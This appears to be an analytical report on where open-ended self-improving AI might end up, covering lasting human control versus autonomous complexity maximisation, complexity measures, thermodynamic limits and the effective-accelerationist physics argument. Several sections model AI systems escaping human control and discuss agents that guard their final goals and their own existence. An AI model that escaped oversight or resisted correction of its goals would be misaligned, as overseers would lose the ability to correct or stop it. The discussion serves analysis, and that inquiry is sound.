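# Likely end states of open-ended self-improving AI: human control and autonomous complexity maximisation

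## What open-ended self-improvement is and what an end state would be

Open-ended self-improving AI is AI designed to keep producing new things, and to keep getting better at producing them, with no point at which the work is finished. The idea grew out of two lines of research. Artificial life researchers, who write programs that imitate evolution, wanted software that keeps inventing, as nature has. Separately, mathematicians and computer scientists have asked since at least the 1950s what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can.

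Nobody knows where an open-ended self-improving AI would end up. People often debate two possibilities. In one, humans permanently keep the ability to set, correct and stop what AI systems do, including their long-run direction. In the other, the systems become autonomous agents that pursue complexity for its own sake, or negentropy (roughly, a measure of how far something is from complete disorder). For each outcome, whether it will happen, whether anyone could build it and whether it would be good are separate questions, and an argument about one does not by itself settle the others.

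### Open-endedness

Much recent work starts from the definition by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, programs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches, and after t artifacts has a model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error when a model built on the first t artifacts has to predict artifact number T, and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

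for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict is always still to come. The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that a longer history always lowers the error on a given later artifact. A system is open-ended, for that observer, when both conditions hold.

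A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because its output soon stops being novel. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, the surprises continue, but the output is not learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

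Whether a chess engine is open-ended depends on the observer. The artifacts here are the successive versions of a program that trains by playing against itself. Strong human players see winning moves they would not have predicted and improve by studying them, so for a time the program is open-ended to them. At some point, an average player can no longer learn anything from its style. Hughes and colleagues, who work through the case of Go, add an observer who already knows perfect play, measures each version's results against that standard, and never sees anything new. Chess is also a finite game, so perfect play exists and the novelty must run out.

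Human science does better, because a student who knows Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each helps with what comes after. The student also pays attention to a paper's method and ignores its font. The definition accounts for what is "interesting" through this choice of what counts as an error.

Two features of the formulas matter for end states. First, Hughes and colleagues restate novelty in terms of compression, as growth in the number of bits the observer needs to encode the artifacts. An open-ended system therefore produces growing complexity, as its observer measures it, whether or not anything in the system aims at complexity. Second, the surprise need not grow without limit. For example, an error of 1 + 1/t − 1/T satisfies both conditions, since it rises with T and falls with t, but it never exceeds 2. A system could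 therefore meet the definition forever while its novelties got smaller and smaller.

Observers have limited time, so Hughes and colleagues also describe some systems as open-ended only up to a time horizon. For AdA, a game-playing agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, they put this horizon at about one month of training, after which novelty began to level off. Observers also have limited memory. Once an observer starts to forget earlier artifacts, it can no longer use them to understand later ones, and the system stops being open-ended for that observer even if it keeps producing new artifacts.

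Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show that an agent is becoming more capable, because it could produce new and learnable strategies forever without learning anything that helps it perform better. They instead measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given expected reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can make that quantity, averaged over time, grow in proportion to time. A choice among finitely many actions does not qualify, because identifying the best action takes only a bounded amount of information. An example that qualifies is an endless list of items, each with an unknown value that is negative on average, from which the agent picks a finite set and receives the total value plus noise as its reward. There are always more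 items worth learning about, even in a variant where the reward can only be 0 or 1.

I think the objection is right about capability, but the rival definition so far covers only a simple class of repeated-choice problems, while the older one also applies to science and evolution.

### Self-improvement

The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.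 Quotations often omit this condition, but a fuller one on Bookmate, a reading site, includes it. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would come up with.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument as three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that, if so, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will soon follow. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention stops development.

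The argument depends mostly on its last step, and Thorstad (2024) contends in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has justified it. Fast growth often flattens out, and good ideas become harder to find. New drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips still improved at the old pace over that period because funding and the number of researchers grew greatly. Good's loop would also add researchers, in this case artificial ones, but whether it would add them fast enough to offset falling productivity is an empirical question that neither side can settle by argument alone.

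A self-improvement loop can be a single program rewriting itself, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts arrangements of people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, provided that the gains of one round add to the capacity for the next. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is at the strict end of this range. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. The self-editing coding agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) are similar but practical systems.

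Self-improvement towards a fixed target can end once the target is reached. A program that edits itself to score higher on an arithmetic exam has nothing left to do at full marks. Hughes and colleagues describe an AI-building algorithm whose objective is to pass a Turing test, which means being mistaken for a human in conversation. Once it succeeds, it no longer needs to produce anything new. Even a system that never stops learning may not be open-ended, because it may cycle through the same few strategies. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, a process that converges. They reserve "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it.

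That is a different meaning from the one above, and a system can fit either one without fitting the other. A system that rewrites its own criteria might end up giving itself full marks for everything, and then it would produce nothing new. Biological evolution is a standard example of open-endedness, but it involves no AI editing itself. From here on, this report uses "open-ended" in the earlier sense of novelty plus learnability.

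Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would have to outdo people at discovery, among other things. This is a fair reason to expect such a system to be capable of open-ended discovery, but it doesn't show whether the system would use that ability forever or care about doing so.

### Goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with so many final goals that very different agents would share them. Increasing complexity can be either kind of goal. A complexity maximiser is an agent whose final goal is to increase some stated measure of complexity or negentropy. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips might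 also build intricate mines, factories and power stations, and the two might look much the same from the outside for a long time. But the paperclip maker would scrap everything it had built if it found a simpler way to make more paperclips, and the complexity maximiser would have no such reason to simplify.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system could apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He grants some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely people or evolution are to produce them. It therefore does not rule out complexity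 maximisers, but it does imply that high intelligence alone is not enough to conclude that a system will pursue complexity. Philosophers dispute the thesis, and *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tests it and its companion claims from four directions, including moral realism.

### Three senses of "end state"

An open-ended system can have an end state, even though *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, describes open-ended evolution as never settling into equilibrium. The system's outputs can keep changing after the conditions that produce them have settled. For example, the rules of chess have stayed much the same for centuries, but players still play games that no one has played before.

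In one sense, an AI system reaches an end state when its final goals stop changing. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this. An agent is more likely to get what it now wants if its future self still wants it, so it has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

An end state can also mean a distribution of power that challengers can no longer overturn. The extreme case would be a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. It might be a human government, an AI, or some combination, and its goals could keep changing after its position was secure.

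The remaining kind of end state is a physical limit. Chalmers notes that speed and intelligence cannot grow forever if energy is finite, though they might reach the limits of what physics allows, and human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. AdA's plateau came from the size of the agent and the limited variety of its tasks, not from physics, and a larger agent with richer tasks would have gone further.

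How permanent an end state is depends on the chance of leaving it. Suppose the world is always in one of two states: people control the AI systems (H), or the systems run autonomously (A). In each period, the world has a chance p of passing from H to A and a chance q of passing back. If q is zero, A is an absorbing state, meaning that the world cannot leave it. Starting from H, the chance that people keep control for n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, this is about 37 per cent after 100 periods and below 1 per cent after 500.

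If both chances are constant and above zero, the two states are recurrent, meaning that the world leaves each of them and is certain to return. Neither is then an end state, but the share of time spent in each settles to a fixed value over the long run. The share spent in H is q/(p + q), which is 80 per cent if p is 1 per cent and q is 4 per cent.

But p may also shrink as people get better at control. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every period, the chance that people never lose control is about 98 per cent, even over infinite time. This chance stays above zero only if the values of p, added up over all periods, come to a finite sum. So the argument that human control must eventually fail because the future is long works only if p does not fall fast enough. For the failure to be permanent, q must also be zero or fall away. Real history has more than two states, and nobody has measured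 p or q.

### The candidate outcomes

Five long-run outcomes are worth keeping apart.

| Outcome | Who sets the direction | What happens to goals and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting human control | People | People can revise the goals of AI systems indefinitely |
| Autonomous complexity maximisation | AI systems | The final goal is more of some stated measure of complexity or negentropy |
| Autonomous pursuit of an arbitrary goal | AI systems | The final goal is something else, such as paperclips or digits of pi |
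| Endless drift | Nobody for long | Goals and power keep changing, and no arrangement lasts |
| Stagnation | People, AI systems or nobody | Improvement stops, for lack of ideas, resources or room to grow |

The listed end states can overlap and may not cover every outcome. Stagnation could occur while people are still in charge, and people and AI systems might share control in ways that fit neither of the first two rows.

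Still, it is enough to show that lasting human control and autonomous complexity maximisation are not the only possibilities. Neither occurs if an AI escapes control and fills the world with paperclips, or if there is endless drift. Each also combines answers to two separate questions, who decides and what the goal is, and those answers can be combined in other ways. For example, people who stayed in control might tell their machines to make the world more complex.

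Even if human control cannot last, that alone is therefore no reason to expect complexity maximisation. That conclusion also requires the premise that AI systems outside human control would tend towards this final goal rather than the many others they could have. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone would not produce this tendency. It would have to come from physics, from competition between AI systems, or from what their designers chose to build.

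## What entropy, negentropy and complexity measure

An AI whose final goal was to increase complexity or negentropy would need a way to measure it, and the available measures differ widely. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a list of 31 definitions of complexity. Some measures give random noise the highest possible score and others give it a score near zero, so what the AI built would depend largely on which measure it used.

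### Entropy, negentropy and free energy

Entropy measures how many possibilities remain open. In Ludwig Boltzmann's version, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Claude Shannon's version also covers arrangements that are not equally likely:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of arrangement i and the answer comes out in bits. Physicists use the same formula, in other units, under the name of Gibbs entropy. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, point out a difference between the two versions. Boltzmann's depends on which arrangements someone has decided to group together, and it can be large even for a person who knows the exact arrangement. For that same person, Shannon's is zero.

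Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system could have and the entropy it does have:

J = S_max − S.

A system's maximum entropy depends on its circumstances. For a gas in a box, it depends on the gas's energy, the number of particles and the size of the box. Erwin Schrödinger introduced the idea of negentropy in *What is Life?* (1944), where he wrote that organisms feed on "negative entropy".

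For example, three light switches have eight possible settings. If all eight are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is the maximum, so the negentropy is zero. If one setting is certain, the entropy is zero and the negentropy is 3 bits. If four of the settings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the negentropy is 1.25 bits.

So maximal negentropy means no variety. Negentropy also doesn't depend on which setting the switches are in. A library in which every letter is known and fixed has the same negentropy whether the books contain the plays of Shakespeare or the letter A repeated throughout, so a literal negentropy maximiser would have no reason to prefer the plays. It would try to acquire a fourth switch, because four switches in a known setting have 4 bits of negentropy. For the same reason, it would collect as much matter as it could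 and keep it in a known, fixed state.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. The usual formula is F = U − TS, where U is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. A lake at the same temperature as its surroundings contains a great deal of energy, but none of it can run an engine. The most work a system can do as it settles into equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T is the amount by which F exceeds its equilibrium value. If all the arrangements have equal energy, as with idealised switches, this amount is T times the negentropy J. Each bit of negentropy can then provide at most kT ln 2 joules of work, so it provides less in colder surroundings.

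### Three ways to measure a single object

Shannon entropy and the negentropy that goes with it describe probabilities. To ask whether one particular object is complex, one needs something else, and the usual starting point is Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : p outputs x}.

Here x is a string of bits, p is a program for some fixed general-purpose computer, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Choosing a different programming language changes K by at most a constant, because one can write an interpreter for the first language in the second. No algorithm can compute K for every string. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper bound on K, because the decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that outputs the string.

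Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring running time instead. The logical depth of x is

D_c(x) = min{time(p) : p outputs x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + c}.

The allowance c admits programs slightly longer than the shortest one, because otherwise a one-bit difference in length could change the measured depth enormously. An object is deep if every short program that produces it takes a long time to run.

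Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced, tries to separate an object's regularities from its accidents and measure only the regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, gave it a precise form. They treat a theory M of the string x as a probability distribution over strings. K(M) is the length of the theory, and H(M), its entropy, is how much the theory leaves to chance. A good theory makes x a typical outcome, with a probability not much below 2 to the power −H(M), and keeps the sum of K(M) and H(M) close to K(x). The effective complexity is the length of the shortest good theory:

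E(x) = min{K(M) : x is typical of M and K(M) + H(M) ≤ K(x) + Δ},

where Δ is a small tolerance.

Four strings of n bits show how much these measures differ. The first is all ones, the second records n tosses of a fair coin, and the third is the first n binary digits of pi. The fourth gives the answers to hard satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes it true. Suppose a short program generates a list of hard formulas in which formula i has i variables. Bit i of the fourth string is 1 if formula i has a solution.

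| String | Entropy of its source | Negentropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0 | n | about log₂ n | low | low |
| Coin tosses | n | 0 | about n | low | low |
| Digits of pi | 0 | n | about log₂ n | low | low |
| Satisfiability answers | 0 | n | about log₂ n | very high, unless a shortcut exists | low |

For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so the program needs roughly 20 bits to state the string's length, plus a fixed number for its instructions. No such short program exists for the coin tosses, so the shortest one contains the whole string and prints it. Printing is quick, so the coin-toss string is shallow. The digits of pi look irregular, but they are shallow too because there are fast methods for computing them.

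The satisfiability answers also come from a short program, which tries every combination of true and false. For formula number 1,000, it tries up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all such problems, but nobody has proved it. The claim that the string is deep depends on a similar unproven assumption.

In the last column, the strings with short programs score low because effective complexity can't exceed K(x) + Δ. The coin tosses also score low, because the theory "any string of n bits, all equally likely" is short and fits them perfectly. Ay and colleagues prove that incompressible strings never score much above log₂ n.

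### What a literal maximiser would build

A Kolmogorov complexity maximiser would look for a source of true randomness, record as much of the output as it could store, and overwrite anything with a pattern in it. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints out the winner. The winner may look intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the program that specifies the contest. A few million random changes to the winner's genes would probably kill it, even though they would sharply increase its Kolmogorov complexity.

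According to the essay, a closed system without true randomness can never increase its own Kolmogorov complexity. This is slightly too strong, because the complexity can grow by the few bits needed to specify how long the system has been running, about 40 for a trillion steps. Some people have concluded that an AI cut off from the world can't improve itself. The essay rejects this conclusion because nothing shows that a system with higher Kolmogorov complexity is better at solving problems. For example, memorising a file of random bits would raise an AI's Kolmogorov complexity without making it more capable.

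A logical depth maximiser would run long computations and keep the results. It could not take shortcuts, because under what Bennett called the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. This makes depth harder to increase quickly than Kolmogorov complexity. Doty and Moser prove that a version of the law also holds for two restricted forms of depth, one based on very simple machines and the other on limited running time. But the results need not be anything that anyone wants, so a planet covered in computers working through random logical formulas might score higher than one covered in forests and cities.

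Depth can also be low for things people would call complex. Aaronson and colleagues observe that a short, fast program can produce an elaborate picture, as Conway's Game of Life does by applying a few rules to a grid of cells. According to *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016), some highly organised objects have low depth because their organisation lies in a long description rather than a long computation.

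A maximiser would struggle to use effective complexity, even though it looks like the best candidate on paper. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have effective complexity close to their full length, and that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must also have astronomically large depth. Aaronson and colleagues report that the only known way to produce a string with high sophistication, a closely related measure, is an exotic construction designed to do so. They also show that a short program with random steps will almost always produce something of low sophistication, because "a typical output of this program" is a short and accurate description of the result. If the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe amount to such a program, a rainforest and a cloud of gas both have low sophistication.

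One solution is to limit the computing time that a description may use, so that "run the universe until now" no longer counts. The other, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested, is to require that the theory account for certain properties. Ay and colleagues imagine a physicist who thinks it important that a constant of nature is about 1/137 and accepts only theories that explain this value. This physicist tends to find more effective complexity in the universe than a colleague who regards the value as an accident. The measure can then distinguish a rainforest from a gas, but only after somebody has decided which properties of the rainforest the theory must account for.

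*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes the first approach. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding what remains unpredictable to that observer. To an observer without the time to solve the formulas, the satisfiability answers would look much like coin tosses. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also depends on what an observer can learn. By design, epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a given task, so a maximiser could fill the world with invented languages that take years to learn and that nobody uses.

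### The coffee automaton

When someone pours cream into coffee, the two liquids begin as separate layers and end as a uniform brown. Both states are easy to describe, but the tendrils and swirls that form in between are not. Entropy rises the whole time, so it can't account for why the middle is harder to describe than the beginning or the end.

Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure this with a simulation they call the coffee automaton. It is an n-by-n grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version the particles interact, and at each step the program swaps a neighbouring pair of one cream and one coffee particle. In another, each cream particle moves at random, independently of the others, and any number can occupy the same cell.

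To estimate entropy, they compressed the grid with gzip and recorded the file size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it, which removes the noise and leaves the large-scale pattern. They then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result. The size of this second file estimates apparent complexity, H(f(x)), where x is the grid, f is the blurring and H is any of the entropy measures.

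Entropy rose and levelled off in both versions, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Maximum entropy grew in proportion to n², the number of cells, but peak complexity grew only in proportion to n. The time to reach peak complexity grew in proportion to n².

Part of this was an artefact. Where the blurred grid shades gradually from coffee to cream, some row of cells lies on the boundary between two categories, and tiny fluctuations make it look intricate. The researchers corrected for this by using seven categories and adjusting cells that differed slightly from the rest of their row. After the correction, the hump almost disappeared for particles that did not interact but remained for those that did. A proof supports the first result by showing that, with independent particles, the blurred grid rarely differs much from its average. That average can be calculated from n and the time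 elapsed, so the grid never becomes complex, which shows that rising entropy alone is not enough to produce complexity.

There is no proof that the swirls formed by the interacting particles are complex. Compression gives only upper bounds, so a shorter description might still show that they are simple. A maximiser could also exploit the choice of blurring by colouring the grid in random tiles, each somewhat larger than the area over which the measure averages. The tiles would survive the blurring, and for a fixed tile size their complexity would grow as n², faster than anything that mixing produced.

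Modis claims to find a similar rise and fall in human history, with the peak at about the present. He groups 128 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, into 14 clusters and assumes the clusters are equally important. He then calculates the complexity each one added by dividing its importance by the time until the next cluster. This is weak evidence, because closely spaced milestones automatically count as high complexity and people tend to list more events from the recent past. Modis also chose a bell-shaped curve before fitting it to 13 points, so the model already included a decline.

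### Why negentropy can only be spent

The second law of thermodynamics holds that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. If the system's maximum entropy stays the same, its negentropy J = S_max − S can only stay constant or fall. A refrigerator increases the negentropy of the food inside it, but uses up at least as much elsewhere. Living things do the same with sunlight. In a closed universe, no policy can increase total negentropy, and people can influence only how fast it falls and what they use it for.

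Our universe, however, is expanding. The expansion cools the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which creates new temperature differences that an engine could exploit. The supply of these differences depends on how the universe expands, and there is no known way for any agent to increase it.

The coffee cup shows why conserving negentropy and producing complexity are different goals. The cup has the most negentropy when the cream lies on top, so a negentropy maximiser would stop it from mixing, and no swirls would form. An agent that wanted as much entropy as possible, as soon as possible, would stir vigorously. An agent that wanted apparent complexity would have to let the liquids mix, but would prefer them to stay half mixed for as long as possible.

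Computing also uses up negentropy, and Rolf Landauer found the minimum price. Suppose a memory contains N random bits and someone resets them all to zero. The memory's entropy falls by Nk ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. If the surroundings have temperature T, they have to absorb NkT ln 2 joules of heat, and something has to supply that energy as work. The minimum cost per bit is therefore

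E = kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature, takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of the background radiation, the minimum is a hundredth of that. One joule could therefore erase up to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and 3.5 × 10²² at 3 K.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. A computer could in principle keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to where it started, with no minimum energy dissipation for the steps in between. But any real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Running faster also dissipates more energy, because driving the machine forward creates a kind of friction. But errors build up over time, so if negentropy is the scarce resource, the best speed is somewhere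 between the slowest and the fastest possible.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation might be able to compute more by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced alien civilisations are therefore aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. They suggest that early civilisations expand, secure their resources and then go quiet until the universe has cooled, which would explain why nobody has seen them. The background temperature should level off in about 1.4 trillion years, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could at 3 K. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

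A civilisation could also get more erasures from the same store of energy by using it more slowly, because using power heats the civilisation. When that heat dominates, its temperature grows as the fourth root of its power, so cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 gives ten times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues estimate 10⁸⁰ erasures for a civilisation that burns the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies within 10³³ years, and 10⁹³ for one that runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin for more than 10⁴⁴ years. The second figure assumes that matter lasts that long, but protons may decay first.

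Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument confuses energy with free energy. This is the same Bennett who devised logical depth. Landauer's price in joules depends on temperature only if the entropy has to go into surroundings at that temperature. It could instead go into any object that is not yet at its own maximum. Take two blocks of metal, one hot and one cold. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine and put the unwanted entropy into the cold block, and this can continue until the blocks are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase is

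(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

which is the negentropy of the blocks measured in bits. One bit of negentropy pays for one erasure, today or in a trillion years. The present universe is full of things at different temperatures, so on this view the aliens have no reason to sleep.

Waiting does pay in one situation. Suppose everything within reach has settled to a single temperature, and the only difference left is between that matter and a colder sky. If the matter is r times as hot as the sky and has heat capacity C, it can power at most

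N = (C / k ln 2)(r − 1 − ln r)

erasures. When r is 10, the last bracket comes to about 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the sky has cooled by another factor of ten, r is 100 and the bracket is about 94, or 14 times as much. A "greedy" civilisation that uses the difference at once gets the 6.7 and then almost nothing more, because it keeps its matter at the temperature of the sky as the sky cools. Even here, Bennett and colleagues suggest, it could build large insulated containers, trap some of the background radiation inside and use that as another place to put entropy. It would have to wait only after running out of matter to build them with.

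The reply seems right about the physics of the present universe. It removes the reason to stay asleep, but it gives a civilisation a stronger reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter is worth having. The advice not to waste free energy still holds, because heat that flows from a star into empty space without driving anything is lost to both kinds of civilisation.

Saving free energy and burning it quickly are opposite policies, though both are linked to the word "negentropy". An agent that saves free energy would try to slow down or harness every process that lets heat escape unused. Sandberg and colleagues expect such agents to leave traces, such as fewer very massive stars, whose collapse into black holes locks matter away. An agent that aims to produce entropy as fast as possible would speed these processes up. Causal entropy, which measures how many future paths are open to a system,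 is a different quantity, and a system can increase it without following either policy.

The civilisations in this dispute save negentropy only to use it later for computing, art or whatever else they value. A literal negentropy maximiser would plan no later use and would count every bit it used as a loss.

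## Whether physics pushes intelligence towards greater complexity

The laws of physics might steer intelligent systems towards complexity, whatever their designers intended. Effective accelerationists (e/acc), a loose online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible, hold a view like this. Two of the movement's early writers, under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out the argument from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in 2022.

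### The effective accelerationist argument

The post is a list of quick notes, but one can arrange its main claims as an argument:

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter supplied with energy from outside rearranges itself so that it captures and uses up more of that energy.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
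3. Replication and evolution are special cases of this, because more copies use up free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is another special case, on a shorter timescale, because it helps organisms find resources. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same.
5. Higher intelligence is therefore more likely to spread, and nothing ties it to biology.
6. The future belongs to ever larger and smarter civilisations, which will have to move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars.
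7. People should help this along, and so follow the "will of the universe".

The post also argues against central control, because planners cannot model a chaotic economy well enough to steer it and their attempts reduce the variety that adaptation needs. This argument could be true even if the physics were wrong.

Nearly everything else depends on the claim that the universe exponentially favours the capture of free energy. The post credits dissipative adaptation to the physicist Jeremy England and derives it from a theorem named after Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks.

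### What the Crooks relation compares

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start from the version that Crooks published in 1999. A collection of particles exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, while an outside force pushes on it in some pattern over time. Pick one exact path that the particles might follow. Then

P(reversed path) / P(path) = e^(−Q/kT),

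where Q is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. In the reversed path, the particles start where they ended, with their velocities flipped, and the outside force runs backwards.

For example, a path that releases 20 kT of heat is about 500 million times as likely as its reversal, and one that releases 40 kT is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. The ratio grows exponentially with the heat released.

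But the relation compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process in reverse. Suppose a system has two possible futures, each consisting of a single path. Future A releases 100 kT of heat and future B releases 10 kT. The relation holds if A has a 10 per cent chance and B a 90 per cent chance, provided that A's reversal has a probability of 0.1 × e^(−100) and B's has a probability of 0.9 × e^(−10). It also holds if A has the 90 per cent chance and B the 10 per cent chance, with the reversal probabilities changed to match. The heat released therefore determines how hard each future is to undo, but it doesn't determine which one will happen.

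### The cost of making a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied the same reasoning to living things. Let I be a flask with one bacterium in it and II the same flask with two. On average,

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ −ln P(II → I),

where ΔS is the change in the flask's own entropy, in units of k, and P(II → I) is the chance that one of the two bacteria turns back into food within one division time. The less likely this is, the more entropy the division must produce.

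The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes. He reasoned that a cell is less likely to turn back into food in that time than to have all 1.6 billion of its peptide bonds break, and each bond normally lasts about 600 years. From this he calculated a minimum heat release of about 75 kT per bond, plus up to 10 kT to offset the new cell's internal order. Real cells release about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum.

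He also looked at a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole and releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16. That is more than the reaction has available, so DNA couldn't copy itself this way that quickly.

A process that must dissipate a minimum amount of heat is not driven forward by dissipating more. A car needs a certain amount of fuel to climb a hill, but burning more fuel with the engine idling does not move it up the hill. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the relation by another route and found the physics credible. In his account, a replicator that dissipates more heat has only the potential to grow faster.

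Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that even the minimum has little to do with how fast populations grow and die. Readers usually take England's result as

σ ≥ ln(g/δ),

where σ is the entropy produced per copy, in units of k, g is the rate at which each individual reproduces and δ is the rate at which each individual reverts to its ingredients. For a population of n, the right-hand side becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. No finite σ can satisfy this for every n, so a real replicator can't have both rates constant.

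Bacteria die at a roughly constant rate, but dying is a separate process from turning back into food. Putting the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula anyway gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT. The bacterium dissipates about 330 billion kT. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, dissipates about 20 kT, so a limit of 7.6 kT for a whole cell rules out practically nothing. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory and objects only to this use of it.

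### Ranking two futures

The effective accelerationists have better support in the work of Perunov and colleagues, who do compare different futures. A system starts in condition I, and after some time it may be in condition II or condition III. If the outside force acts for long enough, and some simplifying assumptions hold, then

ln [P(II)/P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(II)/R(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as a given outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the probability of returning to I in the same time, by the reverse of the likely routes and with the outside force reversed. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by kT. Φ corrects for variation around that average and is, to a first approximation, half the variance of Q/kT.

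If Ω and R are the same for both outcomes, the more likely outcome is the one that releases more heat, and does so more reliably, as it forms. This gives "adaptation" a physical meaning. A child's swing absorbs far more energy from pushes that match its natural rhythm than from pushes at any other rate. Similarly, some arrangements of matter absorb more work from a particular outside force than others do. A system that passes through these arrangements may end up in a shape that looks made for its surroundings, without any copying or natural selection.

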